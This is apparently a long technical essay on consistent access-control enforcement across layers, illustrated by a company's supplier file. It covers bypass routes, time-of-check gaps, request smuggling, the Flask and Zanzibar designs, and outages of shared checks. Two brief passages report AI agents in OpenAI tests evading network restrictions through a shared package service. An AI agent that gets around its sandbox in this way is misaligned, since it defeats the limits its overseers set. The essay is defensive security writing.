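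An application can also get around a restriction when another program or the operating system acts for it. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes several such routes that were easy to overlook in Janus, a security tool that sits between an application and the operating system and approves or refuses the application's requests. An application that may not open a file can sometimes receive it, already open, from another program. One that may not create files can still create one by crashing, because the system saves a record of the crash. Gorski (2020), in *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, found 12 interfaces in Android 9 that improperly opened sensitive files for apps, even though the underlying file permissions denied those apps direct access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal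 tests got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages.

One such helper at the company might be a scheduled job that emails a list of suppliers to the purchasing department every Monday. Anyone who can add an address to the job's mailing list can read whatever it sends, even though nobody thinks of the job as a way to access the supplier file.

### Different rules for the same act

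Even if every route to an operation has a check, an app can bypass a strict check by using a route with a weaker one. In Android 4.4, Shao and colleagues found two interfaces through which an app could change the phone's Wi-Fi settings. One required three permissions, including one that ordinary apps can never obtain. The other required only the remaining two. An app with only those two would be refused by the first interface but could make the same change through the second. An audit that only confirmed that each interface had a check would have missed this.

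One reason security layers disagree is that different people write them. Samsung's phone let any app with permission to make calls send raw commands to the radio, whereas Google's Android 5.0 reserved the same operation for the system. Shao and colleagues conclude that the phone makers and Google's engineers had different understandings of how to protect the operation.

Layers that once agreed can also come to disagree over time. Suppose the company's managers decide that purchasing staff should no longer see bank details. An administrator removes purchasing from the payments application's rules but forgets the reporting tool, which a different team runs. The two routes now disagree because the reporting tool still applies the old rule. The company could miss a copy of the rule each time it changes the policy.

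### Different readings of the same input

The intersection rule assumes that every layer on a route checks the same request. But each layer receives a message, such as a string of characters, and has to interpret it as a request. Let m be the message, r₁(m) the request that a checking layer derives from it, and r₂(m) the request that the system finally carries out. The check establishes only that r₁(m) is allowed, so if r₂(m) is a different request, the system carries it out unchecked.

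Suppose a clerk mistakenly sends the company's server a message containing two supplier numbers. The access check reads the first number and allows the request because the clerk handles that supplier. The database program reads the last number and returns that supplier's record, which the clerk has no right to see. Each program follows a reasonable rule for messages with more than one number, and both would correctly handle a message with only one.

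Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested this weakness in network monitors, which inspect copies of network traffic and raise an alarm when they recognise an attack. A monitor has to predict how the receiving computer will handle each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. It often lacks the information to do this, because some computers discard damaged packets that others accept, and a computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept.

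The researchers wrote 27 scripted tests for three intrusion detection products and one general monitoring engine. Each test sent the same well-known attack on a web server, packaged in a different way. As a control, a real computer at the receiving end printed what it received. Two tests sent the attack plainly to confirm that the four monitors were working, and all of them recognised it.

In seven other tests the researchers split the packets into fragments, which is normal in internet traffic. The receiving computer reassembled the fragments into the complete attack, but all four monitors missed it in every one of these tests that the researchers could run on them. Two of the monitors also made the opposite error. In three tests they accepted data that the receiving computer rejected, and reported an attack each time. An attacker can use that error to mix meaningless data into what the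 monitor reads, so that it no longer detects the real attack.

Those products are long obsolete, and Ptacek and Newsham warn against ranking them by the number of failed tests, since one fault could cause a whole group of tests to fail. But their explanation applies to any layer that infers what another computer will do without information from that computer. Such a layer will sometimes infer wrongly, and an attacker can look for those cases.

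Web servers still have this problem. Before a request to a large website reaches the server that answers it, it usually passes through several others, which may store copies of pages, spread the load or block attacks. In *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks*, Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2025) sort the known disagreements between such servers into three groups: which page the request is for, which site it is for, and where it ends.

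Two servers can differ on where a request ends because HTTP, the protocol for web requests, has two ways of stating a message's length. If an attacker sends a message that gives two conflicting lengths, the server in front may treat it as one long request and the server behind it may treat it as two short ones. The front server has then checked the first request and passed on the second as if it were harmless content. Researchers have known of this attack since 2005. Topcuoglu and colleagues point out that each server may work flawlessly alone, so there may be no faulty component to repair.

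Copying another program's logic doesn't reliably prevent misreadings. Garfinkel reports that Janus at first kept its own record of an application's network connections and worked out file names for itself. Both copies differed from the operating system's version in unusual cases. Experienced programmers wrote the code that tracked connections, and several other people read it, but the mistake was found only during a rewrite years later. Garfinkel's solution was to get this information directly from the operating system.

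### A decision that is out of date

Even if two layers read a request in the same way, its meaning may change between the check and the act. Garfinkel's account of Janus has the clearest examples. In outline, the failure takes four steps:

1. An application asks to open a file by name.
2. Janus looks up which file the name refers to and approves the request.
3. A second program, working with the first, makes the name refer to a forbidden file.
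4. The operating system looks up the name again and opens the forbidden file.

Janus made a correct decision about the file it checked. Garfinkel distinguishes five versions of this failure by what changes between the check and the operation. Someone can redirect a link to a file, move the folder where the system starts its search, or overwrite the text of the request in shared memory. Two parts of the same program can also share a current folder or a list of open connections, and one part can change it while the other waits for approval.

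An attacker can exploit a gap of even a fraction of a second by trying repeatedly. If a change falls into the gap once in 10,000 attempts, a program that makes 100 attempts a second will succeed after 100 seconds on average.

Closing the gap by adding rules proved difficult. Garfinkel considers three ways Janus could handle redirected links. It could stop applications from creating links to restricted files, but existing links would remain. It could stop them from creating or renaming any links, but an application could still rename the folder that contained one. It could refuse to open links, but the available setting checked only the last part of a file's address, and a link could appear earlier in it.

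Making the check and the act use the same copy did work for requests whose text could change. Janus copied the text into memory that the application couldn't alter, and the operating system then read it from there. The code for this made up about a quarter of a component with fewer than 2,000 lines. Janus still couldn't safely handle programs that do several things at once, and didn't support them. Garfinkel reports lessons from building one tool and doesn't measure how often attackers exploit such gaps. Researchers are still studying the technique's pitfalls, as in *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025).

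In an office, the gap between approving a payment and making it can last all night. If a manager approves Friday's payments on Thursday evening and the payment program looks up the account numbers again on Friday morning, a fraudster can change one in between. The company could avoid this by storing the account numbers with the approval and sending the money to those accounts.

### When disagreement is harmless or useful

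Most of the inconsistencies that Kratos found did no harm, and an ordinary app could exploit fewer than one in five of the confirmed cases. Sometimes both routes required permissions that such an app could never have, so it didn't matter that one required more. In other cases, the looser route needed information that the app could get only with the permission that the route didn't check. In others, another condition in the code kept apps from reaching the operation.

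A stricter layer on the same route is also usually safe. If the payments application lets clerks work at any hour but the database refuses all connections after 8 p.m., the two layers disagree about a request at 9 p.m., and the clerk doesn't get in. This blocks some work, and it may create new routes to the data if clerks who are locked out in the evening start keeping their own copies of the file.

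Garfinkel found that refusing a request can leave a program with more rights than granting it would. Some programs start with full control of the computer and then ask the operating system to reduce their rights. If a security layer refuses that request and the program doesn't check the reply, it keeps running with full control. Several common programs on FreeBSD, a free operating system, had this fault. The intersection rule still holds for each request, but a refusal can change what the program can do next.

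Disagreement between layers can even be useful if it is detected. Topcuoglu and colleagues designed a way for web servers to check whether they interpret a request the same way. Each server attaches a note to the request recording the page and site it identified as the target and the message length it determined. The next server compares the note with its own interpretation and ends the connection if they differ. The servers share a secret key, which prevents an attacker from forging the note.

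The researchers built this into four common server programs and made a version for the Cloudflare network. They recreated three attacks, based on a selection of 34 vulnerabilities published in 2024 and 2025, and the design blocked all three. A request and reply took 0.2% to 14.4% longer on the four server programs, while some large requests on Cloudflare took more than twice as long. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and the design can't detect a mistake that all the servers share. It also needs exceptions for intended differences, such as a server that rewrites the site's name to spread the load.

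Ptacek and Newsham had noted a weaker form of the same possibility. Traffic that can deceive a monitor is usually abnormal, so the monitor may be able to detect an attack without identifying which one it is.

This qualifies the advice to choose layers that differ. Two filters can usefully look for different signs of fraud, but they should agree on which supplier, account number and employee a request concerns, or at least stop the request if they disagree.

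### Which disagreements defeat depth

If another route to the supplier file lacks a check or applies a looser rule, the layers give no protection against anyone who can reach that route. The company should therefore list the routes to the file before it buys the seventh safeguard.

Different readings and outdated decisions do more limited damage. They defeat the layers that checked the wrong version of a request, but any layer that checks what the system is about to do still works. In one of Topcuoglu and colleagues' cases, a front server was supposed to keep strangers away from an administrators' page, but the server behind it interpreted the request differently and let them in. If the page itself had required an administrator's login, the attacker would have reached only a login screen. A layer close to the resource is therefore especially valuable, provided it makes its own decision instead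 of relying on an earlier layer's approval.

For the supplier file, that layer could be a database rule that rejects any new account number submitted without two employees' names, whichever program sends it. The rule would not keep the copy on the backup share secret.

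## Does consistency need a shared enforcement point?

The database rule about two employees' names would make the database a shared enforcement point for changes to the supplier table, because the payments application, the agent's update tool and the database administrator all change the table through it. The argument that the company needs one, and can't rely on a careful check in each program, has four premises:

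1. Attackers can choose the least protected route, so depth is only as good as that route.
2. Checks that people write and maintain separately drift apart as routes and rules multiply.
3. Only a check beneath all the routes meets every request.
4. Upper layers rely on lower ones for their own integrity.

If all four are true, consistent enforcement needs a shared point underneath everything else.

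### The least protected route

The first premise follows from the way routes combine, but not every attacker can use every route. For example, the administrator's direct connection may require only a password, but a fraudster abroad can't exploit that if the connection works only from a locked server room.

The lock is itself a check on that route, so the premise is only slightly wrong. For each kind of attacker, the company should compare how often the routes within that attacker's reach let an attack through. The number of checks on a route may not show how well it is protected. One check that misses 1 attack in 1,000 protects better than two independent checks that each miss 1 in 10.

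A new tool can also let more people use an existing route. Before the company bought the agent, a stranger who emailed the accounts department couldn't send anything to the database. The update tool gave the stranger a way to use the payments application's database account, although nobody had weakened any existing check.

### Whether separate checks drift apart

Suppose 12 programs use the supplier file and each has its own copy of the rules. When the managers change a rule, somebody has to update all 12 copies. If each update independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad copy is 11%. After 20 changes, if nobody repairs the mistakes, it is 91%.

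The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern fits the Android study by Shao and colleagues, in which the phone with the most system services also had the most inconsistencies. Sharma and Shah (2026) similarly argue in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that enforcement for AI agents becomes fragmented when developers build controls separately inside each application. Their paper proposes an architecture and doesn't measure the problem.

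A company might instead keep its checks separate and use software to find differences between them. The best-known attempt concerns Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework for adding access rules to the Linux operating system. LSM's programmers placed *hooks* throughout the kernel, the core of the system. At each hook, the kernel calls an installed security module to decide whether to allow an operation.

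They could have put the checks at the system-call boundary, which every program's request for a kernel service crosses. But a program may swap one file for another after the check, as happened with Janus. A hook right beside the operation checks the object that the kernel is about to use. However, operations inside the kernel don't all pass through a single point, so a programmer can forget a hook or use the wrong one.

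In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang describe tools they built to find such mistakes. A modified compiler added code to the kernel that recorded each access to sensitive data, and the tools compared these records with the authorizations the hooks had made. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so they treated an operation with unusual authorizations as suspicious.

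One consistency test uses A(c), the set of authorizations for an operation c. If c₁ and c₂ are the same operation, during the same system call with the same inputs, then A(c₁) should equal A(c₂), whichever path the kernel took through its code. Any difference is a possible error for a person to investigate.

The tools found three errors in the file system's hooks, which developers then fixed. In one suspicious case, a command that set the owner of an open file required two authorizations, while another command used the same ownership field after only one. The tools were fast enough for testing. When they recorded one system call in 20, a set of benchmarks took 3 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 4 seconds.

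This method can only find mistakes in code that runs during the test. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger analysed the source code instead in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002). According to Edwards and colleagues, that approach can cover many more paths, but it tends to raise more false alarms and cannot easily determine which authorization an operation should require.

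The LSM work shows that drift isn't inevitable, but the researchers had two advantages that the company lacks. They had the source code of the whole kernel, whereas the company can't recompile a reporting tool it bought. Their hooks also all consulted the same security module, so the tools looked for missing or mismatched checks and didn't have to reconcile separately written policies. The company could still send a set of test requests through every route each night and compare the results. That work grows with the number of routes, and the company can test only the routes it knows about.

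### Whether the check has to be underneath

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* directly challenges the premise that only a check beneath all routes meets every request. It allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway for an agent's tools and a proxy for its outgoing traffic. Together they must check every security-relevant action, and nothing may bypass them. Three checks on three routes can therefore cover every request as fully as one check underneath, so the premise is false as worded.

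But it is hard to be sure that scattered checks cover everything. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their direct network connections by using a shared package service, which could make outside requests for them. Somebody has to find all such routes, and a lower layer usually has to stop programs from opening new ones.

That lower layer can be simple. The company's database could accept connections only from the payments application and the reporting tool, each of which has its own check. The database would have to identify the two programs but wouldn't need any rule about second employees.

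A low-level check may also be unable to apply the company's rules at all. The *semantic gap* is the difference between the terms a policy uses and the information available at an enforcement point. The table shows how it affects the supplier file.

| Where the check is | What it can normally distinguish | Which requests it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Which program opens the database's files | Every program on that server |
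| Database | The table, the record, the new number and the database account | Every program that queries the database |
| Payments application | The clerk, the supplier and who approved the change | Only requests made through the application |

A check at a lower layer covers more routes to the data but has less information about what each request means. The operating system can reserve the database files for the database program, but it can't distinguish an approved account number from a false one.

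An experiment with AI agents shows the same limit at a higher level. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied agents that use business data under contracts that require certain fields to be protected. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the agent's prompt stated this duty, and in none of 105 when software enforced it on each tool call. But the software recognised fields by name, and it exposed sensitive values in all seven tests where they were outside the named fields.

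The company can narrow the gap by having programs send the database more information. For the database to require two employees' names, each program has to send those names along with the change. A malicious program could send false names, so the database would also need proof, such as an approval signed by the login service. The company would then have to trust the login service too.

Or the company can put the check at the lowest level that has the necessary facts and use the layers below only to prevent anything from bypassing it. Sharma and Shah choose this arrangement for agents. They argue that an operating system's process model can't represent an agent's intent or delegated authority, so they would check policy in a layer above the kernel and leave the operating system to isolate programs.

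But database rules don't apply to the copy on the backup share. The company could create a shared enforcement point by encrypting the account numbers before storing them anywhere and keeping the key in a service that checks each request to decrypt. A thief who took either copy would still need that service to decrypt the numbers.

### What upper layers need from lower ones

The classic case for the fourth premise is *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), by Loscocco, Smalley and four colleagues at the NSA. They disputed the assumption that applications can provide adequate security on top of ordinary operating systems. They argued that the operating system has to protect an application's checks against tampering, bypassing and spoofing (impersonating part of the system).

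"The Inevitability of Failure" divides an application's access check into a decider and an enforcer, which correspond to a decision point and an enforcement point. If malicious software can edit the decider's policy file, it can change the decider's answers. If the decider is a separate program, the software can impersonate it and return "allow". If the software can reach the data directly, it can bypass the enforcer. An application can't prevent these attacks alone, because the operating system controls its files, memory and communication channels.

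Loscocco and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if a cryptographic hardware token works correctly and keeps its keys safe. Malicious software could still bypass the application that is supposed to call the token. Once the user has activated the token, the software could also misuse it, unless the operating system identifies the calling program to the token.

Their main remedy is *mandatory security*, in which an administrator controls the rules and ordinary users and their programs can't change them. An operating system can use such rules to build an "assured pipeline" that forces data to pass through a chosen security program on its way from one place to another. The security program can then apply detailed rules, while the operating system ensures that no data bypasses it.

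The premise is sound, but it doesn't show that all layers need the same foundation. Suppose an employee telephones a supplier to confirm a new account number before the company pays. Malicious software on the company's server can't tamper with the call if the employee gets the telephone number from somewhere else. Loscocco and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for Kerberos, a network login system whose central server normally runs alone on a physically secure machine. Separate foundations also make a common-cause failure less likely.

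But moving the company's decision point to a secure computer doesn't stop malicious software from bypassing it if the software can still write directly to the supplier table. The system that holds the resource must therefore be sound, even if other layers run elsewhere.

Loscocco and colleagues accept that a secure operating system is not enough. For example, an application can better enforce an online shop's requirement for a digital signature on each transaction. They argue from published examples and don't measure how often attackers defeat applications through the operating system, so the paper shows that application security depends on the operating system but not how large the risk is.

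### Four things that routes can share

The debate about a shared enforcement point often fails to distinguish between four things that routes can share: the policy text, the identities and labels it refers to, the decision service, and the enforcement point. The table adds them one at a time.

| What the routes share | How they can still disagree |
|---|---|
| The policy text | Programs use different staff lists or classify data differently |
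| Also the identities and labels | Programs apply the same rules with different code |
| Also the decision service | A program doesn't ask, asks the wrong question, uses an old answer or ignores the answer |
| Also the enforcement point | Another route or copy of the data avoids it |

Suppose the payments application and the reporting tool both contain the same rule, "employees in accounts may read bank details", but the payments application checks jobs against today's staff list and the reporting tool uses last month's. If a clerk has since moved from accounts to marketing, the payments application will deny access to bank details and the reporting tool will allow it.

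Lee and Lee showed that changing the label that classifies a field can change which requests a policy allows, without altering the policy's text. They made 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement and the definitions it relied on, and evaluated each edited version on 344,512 requests. Six edits changed only a field's label. All six changed which requests were allowed, and a program that looked for changes in the text missed them all. Lee and Lee wrote the edits themselves, so the result doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

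Sharing a decision service removes differences in how programs apply the rules. Lee and Lee write that "two deciding components can disagree; one cannot disagree with itself," which is true only for the same question at the same moment. A single service can give different answers before and after a policy change, and programs that store its answers may keep using the old ones. Flask and Zanzibar both had to handle this problem.

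### Flask: one decision service inside an operating system

Flask was a research operating system with a small kernel and separate servers for files, processes and networking. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) describes Flask's main aim as giving every part that enforces policy a consistent view of policy decisions. One security server made the decisions, and the kernel and the other servers each enforced them for their own resources.

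When a program wanted to change a file, the file server sent the security server a label for the program, a label for the file and the permission required. The labels were numbers that only the security server could interpret. The file server therefore contained no policy of its own, and an administrator could replace the policy without changing the file server.

Querying the security server for every decision would have been slow. A minimal exchange of messages between two programs took 13.5 microseconds on the original system and 82.5 microseconds if the kernel had to query the security server. Flask therefore stored earlier answers beside each enforcement point, which reduced the time to 13.8 microseconds in the best case. In a test that compiled a small application five times, the enforcement points needed 681,335 decisions and queried the security server for only 39 of them.

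Compiling files on disk took 4.5% longer than on the original system, and compiling files in memory took 11% longer. Spencer and colleagues call these results inconclusive because the original system was more than twice as slow as a competing one.

Stored answers become wrong when the policy changes, so Flask updated them in three steps:

1. The security server notifies every enforcement point that may hold an affected answer.
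2. Each enforcement point corrects its stored answers and withdraws permissions already in use.
3. Each enforcement point reports that it has finished, and only then does the security server treat the change as complete.

Withdrawing permissions already in use was the hardest part. Unix checks whether a program may write to a file when the program opens it. If an administrator then removes the permission, the program can continue writing until it closes the file. Flask's design covered such cases, but the researchers finished this part only for the kernel, and the file server still couldn't interrupt an operation in progress.

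Flask also had a semantic gap. Its security server based each decision on two labels and a permission, but some decisions depend on other facts. If a program asks for a higher priority, for example, the right decision may depend on how high. Flask could define separate permissions for raising and lowering a priority, but not for every possible value. The researchers proposed adding more detailed questions for the few operations that needed them.

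A shared decision service could not prevent every inconsistency, because programmers still had to decide which permission each operation required and put the check in the right place. The NSA later worked on bringing the Flask design into Linux.

### Zanzibar: one decision service for many applications

Google applied the same division of work across its online services. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that stores permissions and checks access for Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other applications. A permission has the form "user U has relation R to object O", such as "Alice is an editor of this document". Before an application shows Alice the document, it checks with Zanzibar whether she has the relation required to view it.

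Each application can define its own relations and rules, for example that every editor is also a viewer. The applications share a language, a store of permissions and a decision service, but they don't have to share a policy. YouTube and Drive can have different rules about different objects and still be consistent.

In 2019 Zanzibar held more than two trillion permissions and answered more than 10 million queries a second. It ran on over 10,000 servers and kept copies of its data in more than 30 places around the world. Some of these copies will be slightly out of date, which can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. If a server checks Bob's next request against the old list, Bob can read the new text.

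Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a *zookie*, which contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the text, the application obtains a zookie and stores it with the new version. Whenever someone later asks to read that version, the application sends the zookie with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. Bob's removal came before the new text, so the check takes it into account.

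This guarantee doesn't require Zanzibar to always use the latest permissions, so Bob might still see the old text for a short time after Alice removes him. This lets Zanzibar handle most access checks using a nearby copy of the permissions. The table gives response times for access checks during a week in December 2018.

| Age of the zookie | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
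| More than 10 seconds | 3.0 ms | 9.5 ms | 15 ms |
| Less than 10 seconds | 2.9 ms | 60 ms | 76 ms |

Checks with recent zookies are often slower because a server may have to fetch newer data from another region. They were about 1% as common as other checks. For the company, even a 76-millisecond delay before a clerk sees a supplier's record would be negligible.

Zanzibar shows that a shared decision service can be fast enough for very large applications. But the applications still enforce its decisions, and a developer can forget to add a check. The paper is Google's account of its own system, and it doesn't report how often applications' access decisions conflicted before or after they adopted Zanzibar. A shared service also creates risks, since applications have to deny access when the service doesn't respond.

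### The conclusion that survives

Enforcement can be consistent without a single enforcement point beneath every route. Flask had several enforcement points, and Zanzibar serves hundreds of applications that each enforce its decisions. Separate checks can agree even if they share nothing, as long as somebody keeps finding and correcting the differences between them.

If the company wants its routes to stay consistent as people, programs and rules change, it needs one authority for each decision and for the identities and labels that the decision depends on. Every route needs an enforcement point that follows that authority's current decisions, and lower layers have to stop programs from bypassing the enforcement point.

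A shared enforcement point is the simplest way to achieve consistency where the routes already pass through a component that has the necessary facts. The database can do this for changes to the supplier file if it receives proof that both employees approved them. For reading the file, the database isn't enough while the unencrypted copy remains on the backup share. The company should delete that copy, or encrypt it and let the same decision service control who can use the key.

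## The risks of relying on a shared enforcement point

Suppose the company sends every request for the supplier file to one decision service, whether the request comes from the payments application, the reporting tool or the agent. All the routes then apply the same rules, but they also depend on the same service. Layers have to share something to enforce rules consistently, and whatever they share can fail for all of them at once. This can weaken defence in depth, which relies on layers that fail separately.

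A shared check can wrongly refuse requests, as Google's did in June 2025, or wrongly allow them, as Microsoft's did in 2023. These two incidents show how far one fault can spread, but not whether shared services fail more often than separate ones.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud checks that each request from a customer's program is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. A program called Service Control does much of this checking, with a copy running in each region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report explaining how Service Control failed.

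On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, so that any fault would appear in one place first. But the faulty code ran only on a certain kind of policy, and no such policy arrived during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region.

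Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40 minutes. In the Iowa region, the copies of Service Control all restarted at once and overloaded the database that held their policies, so recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google (2025) put the incident at three hours and listed more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Drive and other office services. Infrastructure that customers were already renting kept running. The last product recovered at 6:18 p.m., according to updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

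The fault also disabled the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, which delayed the first notice by about an hour. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Other shared checks have failed in similar ways. Cloudflare (2025) reported that a module in the proxy that applies all its customers' security rules caused an outage in November 2025. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Customers had more errors for 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

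### Microsoft's hosted email, 2023

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated and linked the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

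Microsoft's email service admits users who present a token, a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. Storm-0558 forged tokens using a signing key from 2016 that should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had set up a common service that listed the keys for both consumer and business accounts, and it hadn't adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. The stolen key therefore gave access to essentially any account on the hosted email service. Strong passwords didn't protect these accounts, because the service treated a valid token as proof that the user had already logged in.

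Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Because it also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, its response to the outage left it more exposed to another shared failure.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a rule it had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. It worked despite the forged tokens because it checked how somebody was using a mailbox, not whether the token was valid. The rule limited the damage, but the hackers still downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key.

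### Failing open and failing closed

If a decision service doesn't respond, the enforcement point must either refuse the request (*fail closed*) or let it through (*fail open*).

Cloudflare used both approaches on the day of Google's outage. Many of its products kept settings and identities in one shared store, which relied partly on an outside cloud provider that had an outage that day. According to *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025), Access, which controls who can reach a company's internal applications, failed closed and refused every login that depended on a user's identity. For Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots, Cloudflare switched off some checks so that visitors could continue. While those checks were off, an attacker might have been able to reuse a valid token. Cloudflare's emergency override for disconnecting its WARP network software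 depended on the same store and didn't work.

Suppose the company's decision service stops for an hour one weekday morning, but the login keeps working. In a normal hour, 20 clerks look up 300 supplier records, and colleagues approve six new account numbers.

| Request | If the check fails closed | If the check fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's record | 300 lookups have to wait | Any of the 200 employees, or a thief with one of their logins, can copy the file |
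| Approve a new account number | Six changes have to wait, but can still be ready for Friday's payments | One person can redirect a supplier's payments |

If the clerks can do no other work and each costs $40 an hour, failing closed costs $800. If a redirected payment would cost the company $50,000, failing open on changes is worse when the chance of such a fraud during the hour exceeds 1.6%. That chance may be lower in an accidental outage. But a fraudster who can cause the outage, for example by flooding the decision service with requests, can prepare the false change in advance.

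The company could reduce the loss by rechecking every change from that hour before Friday, but it couldn't recover a copied file, so it should fail closed for both kinds of request. An outage during Friday's payment run doesn't have to stop payments that employees have already approved, if the company stored the account numbers with the approvals.

Other organisations may need to choose differently. If a hospital's decision service stops, a nurse who can't see a patient's allergies may give the wrong drug. The hospital could let staff open records during the outage and review the log afterwards.

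After its outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open when a check breaks, but didn't specify which checks. Failing open makes sense for quotas, because a customer who exceeds one for an hour mainly uses extra capacity, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, where it could expose one customer's data to another.

### Small components and formal proof

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to prove correct. The best-known such proof for an operating system is that of seL4, a small kernel that isolates programs from each other. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. seL4's developers used proof-checking software to verify that the C code does what a formal specification requires.

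The proof took about 12 person-years and cost an estimated $350 per line, or roughly $3 million, according to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. The estimate dates from 2009, and newer tools automate more of the proof, but the paper found that they work best on small, simple modules. The effort required is a strong reason to keep features out of the shared part. But seL4 is small partly because it leaves complex work such as memory management to programs outside the kernel, and the proof doesn't cover those programs.

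seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further limits. For example, the proof that secrets don't leak excludes timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The security proofs also assume that somebody has configured the system correctly, as the seL4 project notes in its list of caveats. If the company configures the kernel to let the reporting tool write to the supplier file, the kernel will faithfully allow it.

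Cedar, an open-source policy language and decision engine from Amazon Web Services, applies formal proof to access decisions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers wrote a simple model of about 1,700 lines and proved properties of it. Cedar denies a request unless at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, regardless of the order of the rules.

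Applications, however, run a different version, about 15,700 lines of production code that the developers tested but did not prove correct. They generated millions of random policies and requests and compared the production code's answers with the model's. They found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through this and other automated testing. They found six of the 21 by comparing the decision code with its model, so the proof alone would have missed them.

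Even if Cedar works as designed, a badly written rule can let a request through. Suppose a company has one rule that permits accounts staff to approve changes, and another that forbids them to approve changes they entered themselves. If somebody misspells a field name in the second rule, that rule causes an error when Cedar evaluates it. Cedar ignores rules that cause errors, so a clerk could approve their own change. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance, but only if the company runs it.

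### Staged changes and stored decisions

Google also promised to spread policy data in stages, with time to detect problems at each one. If a company with ten offices updates one each hour, a rule that blocks everybody will stop work in only one office, provided somebody notices within the hour. The stages have to include requests that the new rule affects. Google had released its code in stages too, but missed the fault because the faulty part never ran during the release.

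But staging a change means deliberately leaving the routes inconsistent until it finishes. If the company dismisses a dishonest clerk and withdraws their access one office at a time, the clerk can still use nine offices during the first hour. The company could withdraw an individual's access everywhere at once and stage only the changes to general rules. It would then need to limit how many people the faster method can affect, because mistakenly withdrawing everyone's access would repeat Google's problem.

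Cedar also provides an automated analysis that compares two sets of rules before a change. It can establish that a rewritten set grants the same permissions as the old one (*Cedar*, 2024). If managers intend to change the permissions, somebody still has to judge whether the new ones are right.

Stored decisions can keep people working while the decision service is down. If they expire after four hours and their ages are evenly spread, three quarters will outlast a one-hour outage. If they expire after 15 minutes, none will. But with the four-hour limit, a clerk who has just moved to marketing could keep their old access for up to four more hours if the decision service can't withdraw the stored answer. A new account number also needs a new decision, so stored decisions help mainly with reading. About 90% of requests to Cloudflare's shared store failed during its outage despite a cache, because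 the cache didn't contain the data they needed.

### Safeguards that can only refuse

A *deny-only backstop* is a safeguard outside the shared check that can refuse a request but can't grant one. The company's database could reject any new account numbers after the first ten in an hour, even if the decision service approves them. An attacker who controlled the decision service would then be limited to redirecting ten suppliers' payments an hour instead of hundreds.

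The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a backstop for logins in which a cloud provider records every token it issues and rejects any token that isn't in the record. This would stop a forged token even if its signature is valid. Google had rebuilt much of its identity system this way after an earlier break-in. The method doesn't work for outside services that rely on the cloud provider's login, and an attacker who could add entries to the record could defeat it.

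A backstop needs a source of information separate from the component it guards against. If the database reads its limit of ten from the shared policy, one bad policy can remove the limit. Backstops also block some legitimate work, such as updating 30 account numbers after a bank merger. A backstop that fails closed adds its own outages. If the decision service and the backstop are each down for one hour a month, at different times, the clerks lose two hours. A backstop also can't correct a wrong refusal, so it wouldn't have shortened Google's outage.

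### Sharing the policy but not the mechanism

The company might try to combine consistency with independence by sharing its policy and identities but enforcing the policy with different mechanisms. The payments application, the reporting tool and the database would each apply the same rules with their own code. The table compares this arrangement with one shared mechanism.

| Fault | One shared mechanism | Different mechanisms, same policy and identities |
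|---|---|---|
| A bug in enforcement code | Affects every route | Usually affects only the routes that use that code |
| A blank field in the policy | May stop every route | May stop some routes, or produce different decisions |
| A stolen signing key | Works on every route that trusts it | Works on every route that trusts it |
| A wrong rule | Applies everywhere | Applies everywhere |

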